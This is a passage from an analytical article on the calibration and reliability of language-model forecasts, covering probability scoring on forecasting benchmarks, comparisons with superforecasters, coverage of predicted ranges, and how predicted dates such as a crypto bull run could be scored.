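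Counting events that happened is the right check if the forecasts are probabilities of "yes". The prompt asked each model to answer yes or no and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". A model that is nearly sure of "no" should write something like 5. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a number below 50 only once. It was most likely stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. This is an inference from the counts, and Nel doesn't discuss it. The prompt may have encouraged the misreading, since it also told models that if they were 70% confident, they should be correct about 70% of the time.

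| Model | Answers of "no" | Numbers below 50 | Mean confidence in the favoured side | Correct answers | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 0.395 |

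Claude mostly followed the instruction, while the other models did so less often or hardly at all. This greatly affects the scores. If GPT-5.2 answered "no, 95" and the event didn't happen, the benchmark recorded a 95% forecast that it would happen, for a squared error of 0.9025. If the benchmark had treated the 95 as confidence in "no", the squared error would have been 0.0025.

The published averages allow a rough correction. Let $c$ be GPT-5.2's confidence in its own answer and let $y$ be 1 when the answer is right. Then

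$$E[(c-y)^2] = E[c^2] - 2E[cy] + E[y] \approx 0.662 - 1.068 + 0.653 = 0.247.$$

The published Brier score is 0.433, and always forecasting the base rate would give 0.24. On this reading, GPT-5.2 did about as well as the base rate rather than far worse.

The model with the worst score was still overconfident. Its mean confidence was 80.1%, but 65.3% of its answers were right, a gap of about 15 percentage points. When its confidence was above 90%, it was wrong on more than one answer in four, while a calibrated forecaster would be wrong on fewer than one in ten. Its corrected calibration error can't be smaller than the 15-point gap, but it may be well under half the published figure. This model was also the one that almost never used the scale as instructed, so Nel's suggestion that extended reasoning damages calibration loses most of its support.

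Claude's error of 0.120 needs a different correction, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.06 by chance on a sample of this size. Few of the 300 questions resemble the ones people ask about their savings. Eight are about financial markets and four are about economics, while 83 are about sport.

### Have models caught up with the best human forecasters?

ForecastBench is the most prominent comparison of language models with superforecasters, people whom researchers selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The test is ongoing, and each round has 500 questions. Half are "market" questions from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from time series such as share prices and economic statistics.

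In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute could not distinguish the accuracy of Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind systems from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no model had done before.

A test with few questions can easily miss a real difference, so failing to distinguish an entry from superforecasters does not show that the two are equally accurate. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries it was between 0.14 and 0.16. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than outperformance. It also warns that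 superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

The result still came sooner than most people had expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the human benchmark by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of these superforecasters doubted the milestone would mean much. One noted that with enough AI entries, some entry would eventually pass the mark by chance.

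Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its objections still deserve an answer. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July claim, the company objects that the human scores come from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and teams do better. The company also says that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, call for a sports database more than judgment.

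The complaint about the old baseline is strong. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, counts 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The complaint about teams matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot, because they probably don't have a team of superforecasters to ask instead.

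Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting or just repeating market prices. ForecastBench shows its participants, human and AI, the market's price for each question ten days before forecasts are due. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A correlation that high could come from copying, but a good independent forecaster would also end up close to an accurate market. It also raises the question of how well someone would score by submitting the price unchanged.

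ForecastBench converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score into an index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{BS}})$, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price they saw | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
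| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have scored better by copying the market price than they did by reasoning about it. Without the price, they scored barely better than if they had answered 50% to every question. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the price would have.

Dominus also argues, too strongly, that none of 527 entries demonstrably beats the price it was shown, after a correction for running so many tests. The tests compare each entry with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate, so an entry that copied the older price exactly would lose. Cassi and the superforecasters both came out ahead of even the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. The uncorrected figures are a fair guide for those two because the public argument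 had already singled them out. They probably do add information to the market price, though most other entries probably don't.

According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward and found it about as accurate as the market. The system relied heavily on market trackers, according to its own explanations. Good Judgment highlights that superforecasters gave the September 2025 cut a 100% chance, while the market put it in the low 90s. But on a single decision, a correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 over a forecast of 92%, and one correct forecast can't show that the extra confidence was justified.

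A team of professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus outscored a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly tournaments between July 2024 and June 2025. Those bots are older than the systems in the July 2026 claim, but the professionals were still ahead of individual bots on Metaculus's running leaderboard in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline.

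### Confidence that ranks forecasts without being calibrated

A forecaster who halves all her probabilities ruins her calibration but keeps her forecasts in the same order, so someone can still use them just as well to tell which of ten events is most likely.

The 2026 football World Cup was a clean test because models forecast every match before it was played. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models on all 104 matches. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately rated its overall confidence from 0 to 1. A forecast's score is the sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and equal probabilities score 0.667.

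Forecasts with higher confidence ratings were more accurate. Between the least and the most confident groups, the average Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423, and the share of matches in which the most likely outcome came true rose from 49.8% to 73.1%. Schröder and colleagues warn that the ratings are not probabilities of being right. The models may have been more confident about matches with a clear favourite, which could also be identified from the betting odds. The outcome probabilities were more reliable, and showed no consistent bias when averaged across the seven models.

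An experiment in pure mathematics shows the difference between ranking and calibration more clearly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability of success for each one, then spent up to three weeks working on them with web search and other tools. The researchers dropped 13 conjectures because somebody had already settled them or the statement was faulty. The model's mean probability for the remaining 87 was 0.617, but it settled nine, a rate of 0.103.

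| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. That is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, and far worse than the 0.09 from always forecasting the true success rate. Still, when a conjecture that the model settled was paired with one that it didn't, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.714). A mathematician with time for only 17 of the problems who picked those with the highest forecasts would have found four of the nine successes.

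The design probably made the overconfidence worse. The model had to find 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success, and no forecast could go below 50%. If fewer than 100 such problems existed, it could complete the list only by inflating its forecasts. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because with nine successes the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.1, and some of those successes were linked problems solved by the same argument. Khaitan and colleagues also tested a model's forecasts of its own work, which is unusual, so their result doesn't imply that a chatbot's 60% chance of a recession really means 10%.

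Still, a reader who sees only one forecast can't use a ranking. Someone who gets "80%" from a chatbot needs to know either how often its 80% forecasts come true or what probabilities it gives for comparable events. A developer with a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes could make the probabilities more accurate, but an ordinary user has no such record.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

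Some forecasting errors are visible before the outcome is known. If a chatbot gives a recession next year a 40% chance in one chat and gives "no recession next year" a 70% chance in another, the two probabilities add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such contradictions in forecasts of share prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict one another. The researchers gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked, in separate sessions, for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations.

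In one bad case, the model gave a 40.00% chance to a return between −1 and 0, a 38.33% chance to one between 0 and 1, and an 81.67% chance to one between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to its probability, but their sum is only 78.33%. At those odds, a gambler could buy a \$1 bet on each of the narrow ranges for 78.33 cents in total and sell a \$1 bet on the wide range for 81.67 cents. Whatever the share does, the payouts cancel out and the gambler keeps 3.34 cents.

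In general, the researchers compute the largest profit that someone could guarantee per unit of money staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens under outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. The result is also the smallest margin within which every probability can be adjusted to make the whole set consistent.

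On average this came to a negligible 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

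Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Most irrelevant remarks made its forecasts less coherent, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The biggest increases in incoherence, up to about tenfold, came when the user expressed optimism or reported a gut feeling of 70%. Adding real information, such as the company's name and a news headline, also increased the contradictions. People who ask a chatbot about their investments often mention their hopes, their holdings and the news.

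Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt nearly eliminated the contradictions. Repeating a question didn't help much, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions. A chatbot that gives the same percentage in several fresh chats may therefore still contradict itself when someone asks about the opposite event.

### From a tuned system to a casual question

Cassi's system on ForecastBench breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and filters the results by relevance and date. It then collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning before producing a final forecast. A person who asks a chatbot whether to expect a recession gets one pass through one model, perhaps with a search. If Cassi's system does match superforecasters, that result applies to the whole system, not to the individual models in it. The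 baseline models that ForecastBench runs without search or market prices are closer to a plain chatbot, and they scored 51.5, compared with 76.6 for Cassi.

Web search closes only part of the gap. In the World Cup forecasts of Schröder and colleagues, web access improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512. Models that could search did so in only 84.5% of cases, and one did so in fewer than half. Asking a second chatbot wouldn't have helped much either, because different models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943.

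In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to forecast the same 104 matches through their consumer interfaces, with web search on. The assistants' probabilities closely followed the betting odds, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.471 to 0.483, compared with 0.469 for the odds.

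Ding and colleagues describe the assistants as underconfident because the assistants' favourites won more often than the stated probabilities implied. But the calibration errors were between 0.068 and 0.116, and with 104 matches a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily show an error of 0.09 by chance. Favourites also did somewhat better at this tournament than the odds implied, so anyone who followed the odds would look underconfident.

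The experiment suggests that a chatbot with web search can give a decent probability when a busy betting market has already produced one that the user could look up. Many questions people ask chatbots have no betting odds, because nobody has defined the event precisely enough to bet on it. "When will the AI bubble burst?", for example, doesn't specify an index or the size of the fall. In all these studies, researchers also told the models to state a probability, which few people do when they ask about the stock market.

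The time horizon differs as well. KalshiBench covers events within 46 days, and most of the World Cup forecasts were made a day or less before the match. According to Good Judgment, the ForecastBench questions that had resolved when it wrote were mostly short-term. If a model gives a 40% chance of a market crash by 2029, it will probably be out of service before anyone can score the forecast.

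## How often do predicted ranges contain the outcome?

Probabilities suit questions about whether something will happen, but people also ask chatbots to predict quantities, such as what inflation will be next spring or how high the gold price will go. If the answer is a single figure, the reader can't tell how far off it might be.

### What a single figure leaves out

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to forecast American inflation every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025. They asked for one number for the current month and one for each of the next twelve. In its first answer, the model forecast inflation of 2.9% for May 2024 and 2.3% for May 2025. The two figures look equally precise, although a forecast for a year ahead should be much less certain than one for the current month.

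Readers can estimate the missing range from past errors. GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts for the current month, averaged within each month, had a mean squared error of 0.080, so a typical error was $\sqrt{0.080}\approx0.28$ percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, a 90% range extends about 0.47 points either side of the forecast. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's estimates of current inflation had a mean squared error of 0.011, which gives a range of 0.17 points either side. A figure of 2.9% is therefore much more precise when it comes from the Cleveland Fed than when it comes from GPT-4 Turbo.

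The record of past errors has to come from forecasts made before the outcomes were known. When the researchers asked the model to forecast as if from dates before its training data ended, its squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's, compared with 7.3 times in real time. Leakage of the outcomes from its training data probably explains much of the difference. With the date set to May 2021, the model predicted 8.6% inflation for May 2022 in 17.5% of its forecasts, although inflation had not passed 5% in the previous ten years. Actual inflation was 8.53%. A range based on errors from these backdated forecasts would be too narrow.

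### Ranges without a probability

Chatbots sometimes give a range without being asked for one. In an example from *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), GPT-5.1 was asked to forecast Montreal's 2027 population. It gave about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. The lower end is based on a decline in line with projections by Quebec's statistics institute, and the upper end is based on the recent trend continuing.

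This range, like ChatGPT's range of 2027 to 2029 for the AI bubble, has no stated probability, so no single outcome could prove it wrong. Even a hundred such ranges would be hard to judge, because if 60 of them contained the outcome, that would be far too few for 90% ranges but too many for 50% ranges.

### Coverage and the Winkler score

Once ranges have a stated probability, researchers can compute their coverage, the share that contained the true value. For $N$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ with outcomes $y_i$,

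$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(l_i\le y_i\le u_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ranges stated at 90% should have a coverage of about 90%. But a forecaster could achieve that by giving an absurdly wide range nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time.

The Winkler interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. With $\alpha$ equal to one minus the stated probability, the score of a single range is

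$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u).$$

Lower is better. For a 90% range $\alpha$ is 0.1, so every unit by which the range misses the outcome adds 20 points.

| 90% range | Score if the outcome is 55 | Score if the outcome is 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 10 | 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 |
| 35 to 75 | 40 | 40 |
| 45 to 60 | 15 | 15 |

The narrow range scores best if the outcome is 55 and very badly if it is 45. Lowering its bottom end from 50 to 45 adds 5 points to the score whatever the outcome, but removes a 100-point penalty if the outcome is 45. If 45 and 55 are the only possible outcomes, the change lowers the expected score when 45 has more than a 5% chance. In general, the expected score is lowest when the range leaves a 5% chance below it and a 5% chance above it, which is why the Winkler score is a proper scoring rule.

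Forecasts of British power prices show why both coverage and width matter. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) compares statistical models, not language models. Two of them gave 90% ranges of almost the same average width, £36.6 and £36.8 per megawatt-hour, but the first covered 91.7% of outcomes and the second 82.3%. A crude benchmark that ignored current market conditions gave ranges averaging £92.7 and still covered only 86.4% of outcomes, because extra width doesn't help much if the range is in the wrong place.

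### A thousand questions from the news

QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026, is the broadest test of the ranges that language models predict. Its 1,000 questions come from news articles and resolve between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology. All 11 models it tested had documented training cutoffs before September 2025.

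The researchers used three settings. In the first, the model received only the question. In the second, it also received background information. In the third, it could run unlimited searches of about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. The main results come from the third setting, in which the researchers asked for 90% ranges.

| Model | Coverage of its 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
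| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

The other three models also fell short of 90%. Even the best model missed about twice as often as its ranges implied. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each figure is about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the shortfall. It could, however, explain the order of models with similar scores.

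Coverage may have been even lower on questions whose answers were not yet known. Two of the paper's three sample questions had known answers before September 2025, which a model with a news search could look up. One asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which they had settled in November 2024. The other asks for the confirmed death toll, by October 2025, of an Air India crash in June 2025, and news reports had given the final figure of 260 that summer. Three examples are too few to show how common such questions are.

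Consistent with this concern, coverage across all models was about 86% on questions that took one round of searching and 65% on those that took five. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that models search more when a question is harder. That is plausible, but a model would also need only one round to find an answer that had already been published.

Every model tended to give wider ranges, relative to the outcome, on harder questions, where the midpoint was further from the outcome. The researchers divided both the width and the error by the outcome, so an unexpectedly small outcome inflates both, which accounts for part of this trend. Still, the width of a range is probably a better indicator of difficulty than the hedges in the factual experiments, which hardly varied with the model's confidence. But the ranges didn't widen enough to keep coverage about the same on easy and hard questions.

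#### Magnitude and units

Ranges for large quantities contained the outcome less often. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000, and several fell below 50%. Sorting questions by outcome exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because the group with the largest outcomes includes more of the questions where the outcome was surprisingly large.

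To compare questions of different sizes, the researchers computed the Winkler score on logarithms. A range of 50 to 60 with an outcome of 45 then scores

$$\ln\frac{60}{50}+20\ln\frac{50}{45}\approx0.18+2.11=2.29,$$

and so does a range of 5 to 6 million with an outcome of 4.5 million. The average for GPT-5.4 was 7.32, which suggests that some misses were enormous. Confusion over units may be one cause. A model that answers in thousands when the question expects single units is off by a factor of 1,000, which adds $20\ln1000\approx138$ points.

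Qin and Andriushchenko interpret Claude Sonnet 4.5's relatively high score as a sign that its ranges were wide but still missed. A few very distant misses would raise the average just as much, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the ranges were wide.

#### Reasoning effort and search

More reasoning raised coverage for some models. With background information but no search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, and Sonnet 4.5's rose from 69.9% to 72.7%. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort (78.4%) and fell to 76.0% at high effort.

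Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found that all the models they tested were severely overconfident when estimating unknown quantities. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but extra reasoning had no consistent benefit.

Search helped the weaker models in QuantSightBench most, particularly GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. For GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, coverage was lower with search than with background information at any level of effort. In a preliminary experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search likewise made already accurate models worse and modestly improved weaker ones. Searching the web first therefore doesn't necessarily make a chatbot's range more reliable.

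#### The requested confidence level

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The models gave wider ranges at higher levels, but at every level the ranges contained the outcome less often than they should have, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

When the prompt left out the confidence level, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the outcome fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. This prompt is closer to an ordinary chat, where few people request a 90% range. However, these figures are averages over news questions answered with a search tool, and the prompt still told the model to be a calibrated forecaster, so ranges in casual answers may contain the outcome less often.

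As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published coverage figures for models released since then. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests language models on numerical series but asks them only for the median. It reports that asking for many quantiles (the values below which given shares of outcomes should fall) caused formatting errors that persisted after retries. In QuantSightBench, newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, although GPT-5.4's coverage was less than one point above GPT-5.1's.

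### Estimates instead of forecasts

In an earlier experiment, the ranges that models gave barely changed with the requested confidence level. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from a science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as powers of ten, so 3 means 1,000. The researchers tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 500 questions. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time.

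GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the outcome 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Asking for 95% or 99% ranges instead of 90% ranges did not meaningfully improve coverage.

Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model infers a reasonable distribution for the answer but has access to only a slice of it on any one attempt. They call this the perception tunnel. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a range covering 99% of the slice has a true coverage of $0.99\times0.65\approx64\%$, and a range covering 90% of it has a true coverage of about 59%. Coverage would therefore level off near 65%, however high a level the user requested.

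If the hypothesis is right, each attempt gives a different slice of the distribution, and a user could recover the full distribution by asking many times. For a 90% range, the user would take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. This works only if the ranges vary between chats. A simpler explanation for the plateau is that the model gives ranges of a familiar width regardless of the instruction, in which case asking again wouldn't help much.

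Some of the misses may come from errors in the answer key. Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres, and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so covering the state in a square grid would take about $3\times10^{14}$ pennies. The key gives $10^{13}$. A model's range of $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ would contain the correct number but be scored as a miss. It's unclear how many other answers in the key are wrong.

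FermiEval also doesn't test forecasts. Better recall or reasoning could remove nearly all the uncertainty about the pennies, whereas next year's inflation depends on events that haven't happened. The 65% therefore shows that these models misjudged their uncertainty about knowable quantities, but it can't be used to estimate how often their forecasts would miss.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. On questions with known answers, they measured how far each answer lay outside the model's range and found the distance that 99% of the answers stayed within. They then extended both ends of every new range by that distance. Coverage rose to about 99%, and the Winkler score fell by 54%.

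The method relies on new questions resembling the old ones, so a correction based on calm years could fail in a market crash. It also needs a record of the model's past ranges and their outcomes.

### Stock returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found much better calibration in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* They gave GPT-4o five to ten years of monthly returns for one unnamed stock. They then asked for the next month's expected return, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% range. They repeated this for 9,954 combinations of stock and month between 1926 and 2023.

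The range contained the actual return about 77% of the time (the paper gives both 76.5% and 76.9%). In an earlier survey of company finance chiefs, 80% ranges for the stock market's return contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

The finance chiefs' results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's because they forecast the whole market, while GPT-4o forecast individual stocks from a list of past returns. Executives who answer the same survey also forecast the same outcome, so a single crash can make most of them miss at once. A better comparison is a simple rule that takes the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same past returns as its range. Its coverage was 79.0%, slightly better than GPT-4o's.

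GPT-4o's ranges were a little too narrow. They averaged 23.4 percentage points wide, compared with 25.5 for the simple rule. If returns follow a normal distribution, narrowing a correct 80% range by that proportion lowers its coverage to about 76%, close to the observed figure.

The single forecasts were worse. GPT-4o expected an average return of 2.2% for the next month, while past returns averaged 1.4% and actual returns averaged 1.1%. Fewer than one in 200 of its forecasts were negative. But the optimism didn't extend to the range. The high end of the range was on average below the 90th percentile of past returns, and actual returns were above the range more often (12.6%) than below it (10.3%).

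GPT-4o also expected recent performance to continue more than it does. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave it twelve weeks of returns for ten stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week. It favoured recent winners, as people had done in the same contests. Recent winners tended to do slightly worse the next week, the opposite of what it predicted.

Forecasts for the whole market showed the same bias. In simulated series, GPT-4o put nearly as much weight on the latest month when gains usually preceded losses as when gains usually preceded further gains. Telling it to avoid human biases had little effect, but giving it a summary of research on this bias reduced that weight by about 40%.

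### Why the results differ

These studies used different confidence levels, which makes their coverage figures hard to compare. One way to compare them is to calculate how much wider the ranges would have to be to reach their stated confidence levels. If errors follow a normal distribution and the ranges are centred correctly, a range that contains 90% of outcomes extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the forecast. A range that contains 79.1% extends 1.256, so it would have to be $1.645/1.256\approx1.3$ times as wide to contain 90%.

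| Forecaster | Information supplied | Stated level | Coverage | Width needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on stock returns | Five to ten years of returns | 80% | 76.5% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in QuantSightBench | Question, background and news search | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 in QuantSightBench | Question, background and news search | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 |
| Small models in FermiEval | Question only | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |

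The multiples are rough, and probably too low for the 99% ranges, because extreme errors are more common in practice than under a normal distribution. But they show that FermiEval's higher confidence level explains only part of the difference, since its ranges were much too narrow even after allowing for that level.

The information in the prompt probably explains much of the rest. A list of past returns shows how much a stock's returns vary, so a language model can give a decent range from the list even if it can't predict the stock's direction. Software built for numerical series also does well under these conditions. *$t_0$* (2026) describes one such model, whose 80% ranges contained 78.4% of outcomes when it forecast from past values alone. A question from the news comes with no such list, so a language model has to estimate a plausible spread from general knowledge and articles, and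 it can also mistake the units or misread the question.

A model can give a good range but a bad single forecast for monthly stock returns because the returns vary so much. An error of one percentage point in the expected return hardly affects whether a range more than 20 points wide contains the outcome, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing investments by their expected return.

Pasting several years of monthly sales into a chat and asking for next month's figure is similar to the task in the stock study. Users can rely much less on the range if they ask what a house will cost in 2030 without providing any figures or specifying a confidence level.

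### The spread inside the model

A model may represent a range of possible numbers even when it writes only one. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave series of numbers to Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, and had it generate the next number 100 times for each series. The spread of those 100 numbers measures the model's internal confidence.

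The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict that spread from the model's activations just after it had read the series and before it had written any of its answer. On artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the numbers the model then generated.

The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar data. On real series, such as counts of births and airline passengers, its 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the model's numbers when it had been trained on series from the same collections, and 82.1% when the collections were new to it. The ranges from a probe trained only on artificial series contained 67.7%.

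This information about spread existed before the model started writing, unlike Gemma 3's evaluation of its own answer, so a model could in principle use it in an opening disclaimer. But the probe was a separate network, and its success doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes a disclaimer or a range.

Piskorz and colleagues also compared the probe's ranges with the model's own numbers, not with the true next value, which is what matters to a user. Even a perfect probe therefore reproduces the model's overconfidence when the model's guesses cluster too tightly. Suppose 90 of the model's 100 numbers lie between 50 and 60, and the probe predicts exactly that range. If the true value is 45, the range still scores 110, as in the earlier example.

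FermiEval compares stated ranges, internal confidence and true answers, although only for GPT-4o mini. Epstein and colleagues built a second set of ranges from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible power of ten. At the 99% level, these ranges contained the answer 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the ranges that the model stated. At the 90% level, coverage rose from 63% to 85%, but the Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 because the extra width outweighed the gain in coverage.

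## How can a predicted date be judged?

Readers may be unable to tell whether a predicted date was right even after it has passed. In November 2026 CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, asked three chatbots when the next bull run, or long rise in prices, would begin for bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. According to its article *When Will the Next Crypto Bull Run Finally Begin?* (2026), Perplexity gave April to June 2027 as "the highest-probability window". Gemini also gave the second quarter, while ChatGPT only rated 2027 as more plausible than the rest of 2026.

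### Event, deadline and probability

Perplexity's reported answer doesn't define a bull run. A bull market is commonly said to begin once prices have risen 20% from a low. CryptoPotato's *We Asked 2 AIs* (2026) reports that bitcoin rose from a low of about \$60,000 in February 2026 to \$74,000 in March, which meets that definition. By June, however, it had fallen below the February low. ChatGPT's standard was stricter, requiring several weeks of higher highs and higher lows. According to The Block's *Bitcoin could trade between \$60,000 and \$90,000 in 2027, CoinShares says* (2026), analysts at Glassnode, a firm that studies cryptocurrency transactions, wanted a weekly close above the 200-week average price, near \$68,000, and new money flowing into bitcoin funds. These definitions could put the start of the same rise months apart.

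Even a definition based on a single price must specify the source of that price. A Reuters report, Profit's *Bitcoin on the cusp of \$60,000 as investors flee risky bets* (2026), puts the February low at \$60,008.52. Garcia's *Bitcoin claws back above \$70,000 after worst day since FTX crash* (2026) reports that bitcoin briefly fell below \$60,000 in the same decline. A bet that bitcoin would fall below \$60,000 that month would pay out based on the second report but not the first. In November, CryptoPotato's *Was Bitcoin’s Drop to \$55K the Ultimate Bottom?* (2026) linked to a story about a brief fall to \$17,000 on the Kraken exchange, while bitcoin's low elsewhere was about \$55,000.

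Someone who predicts a bull run without giving a deadline can't be proved wrong, because the run could always come later. A lower price would refute the claim that "the low is in" for bitcoin, but no price can confirm it, because bitcoin could climb a long way and still fall below the old low ten years later.

Forecasters can also change the predicted date. According to its answer, Perplexity would bring its predicted date forward to the first quarter if bitcoin held above \$82,000, money returned to the funds and the price passed its 2026 high near \$87,000. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but a fair score has to count the November answer as it stood, along with any later ones, because otherwise a forecaster could keep revising the date until it came true.

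Readers could check a version such as "There is a 40% chance that, between 1 April and 30 June 2027, a named price index will have its first daily close at least 50% above its lowest close of the preceding twelve months."

### Turning a window into a distribution

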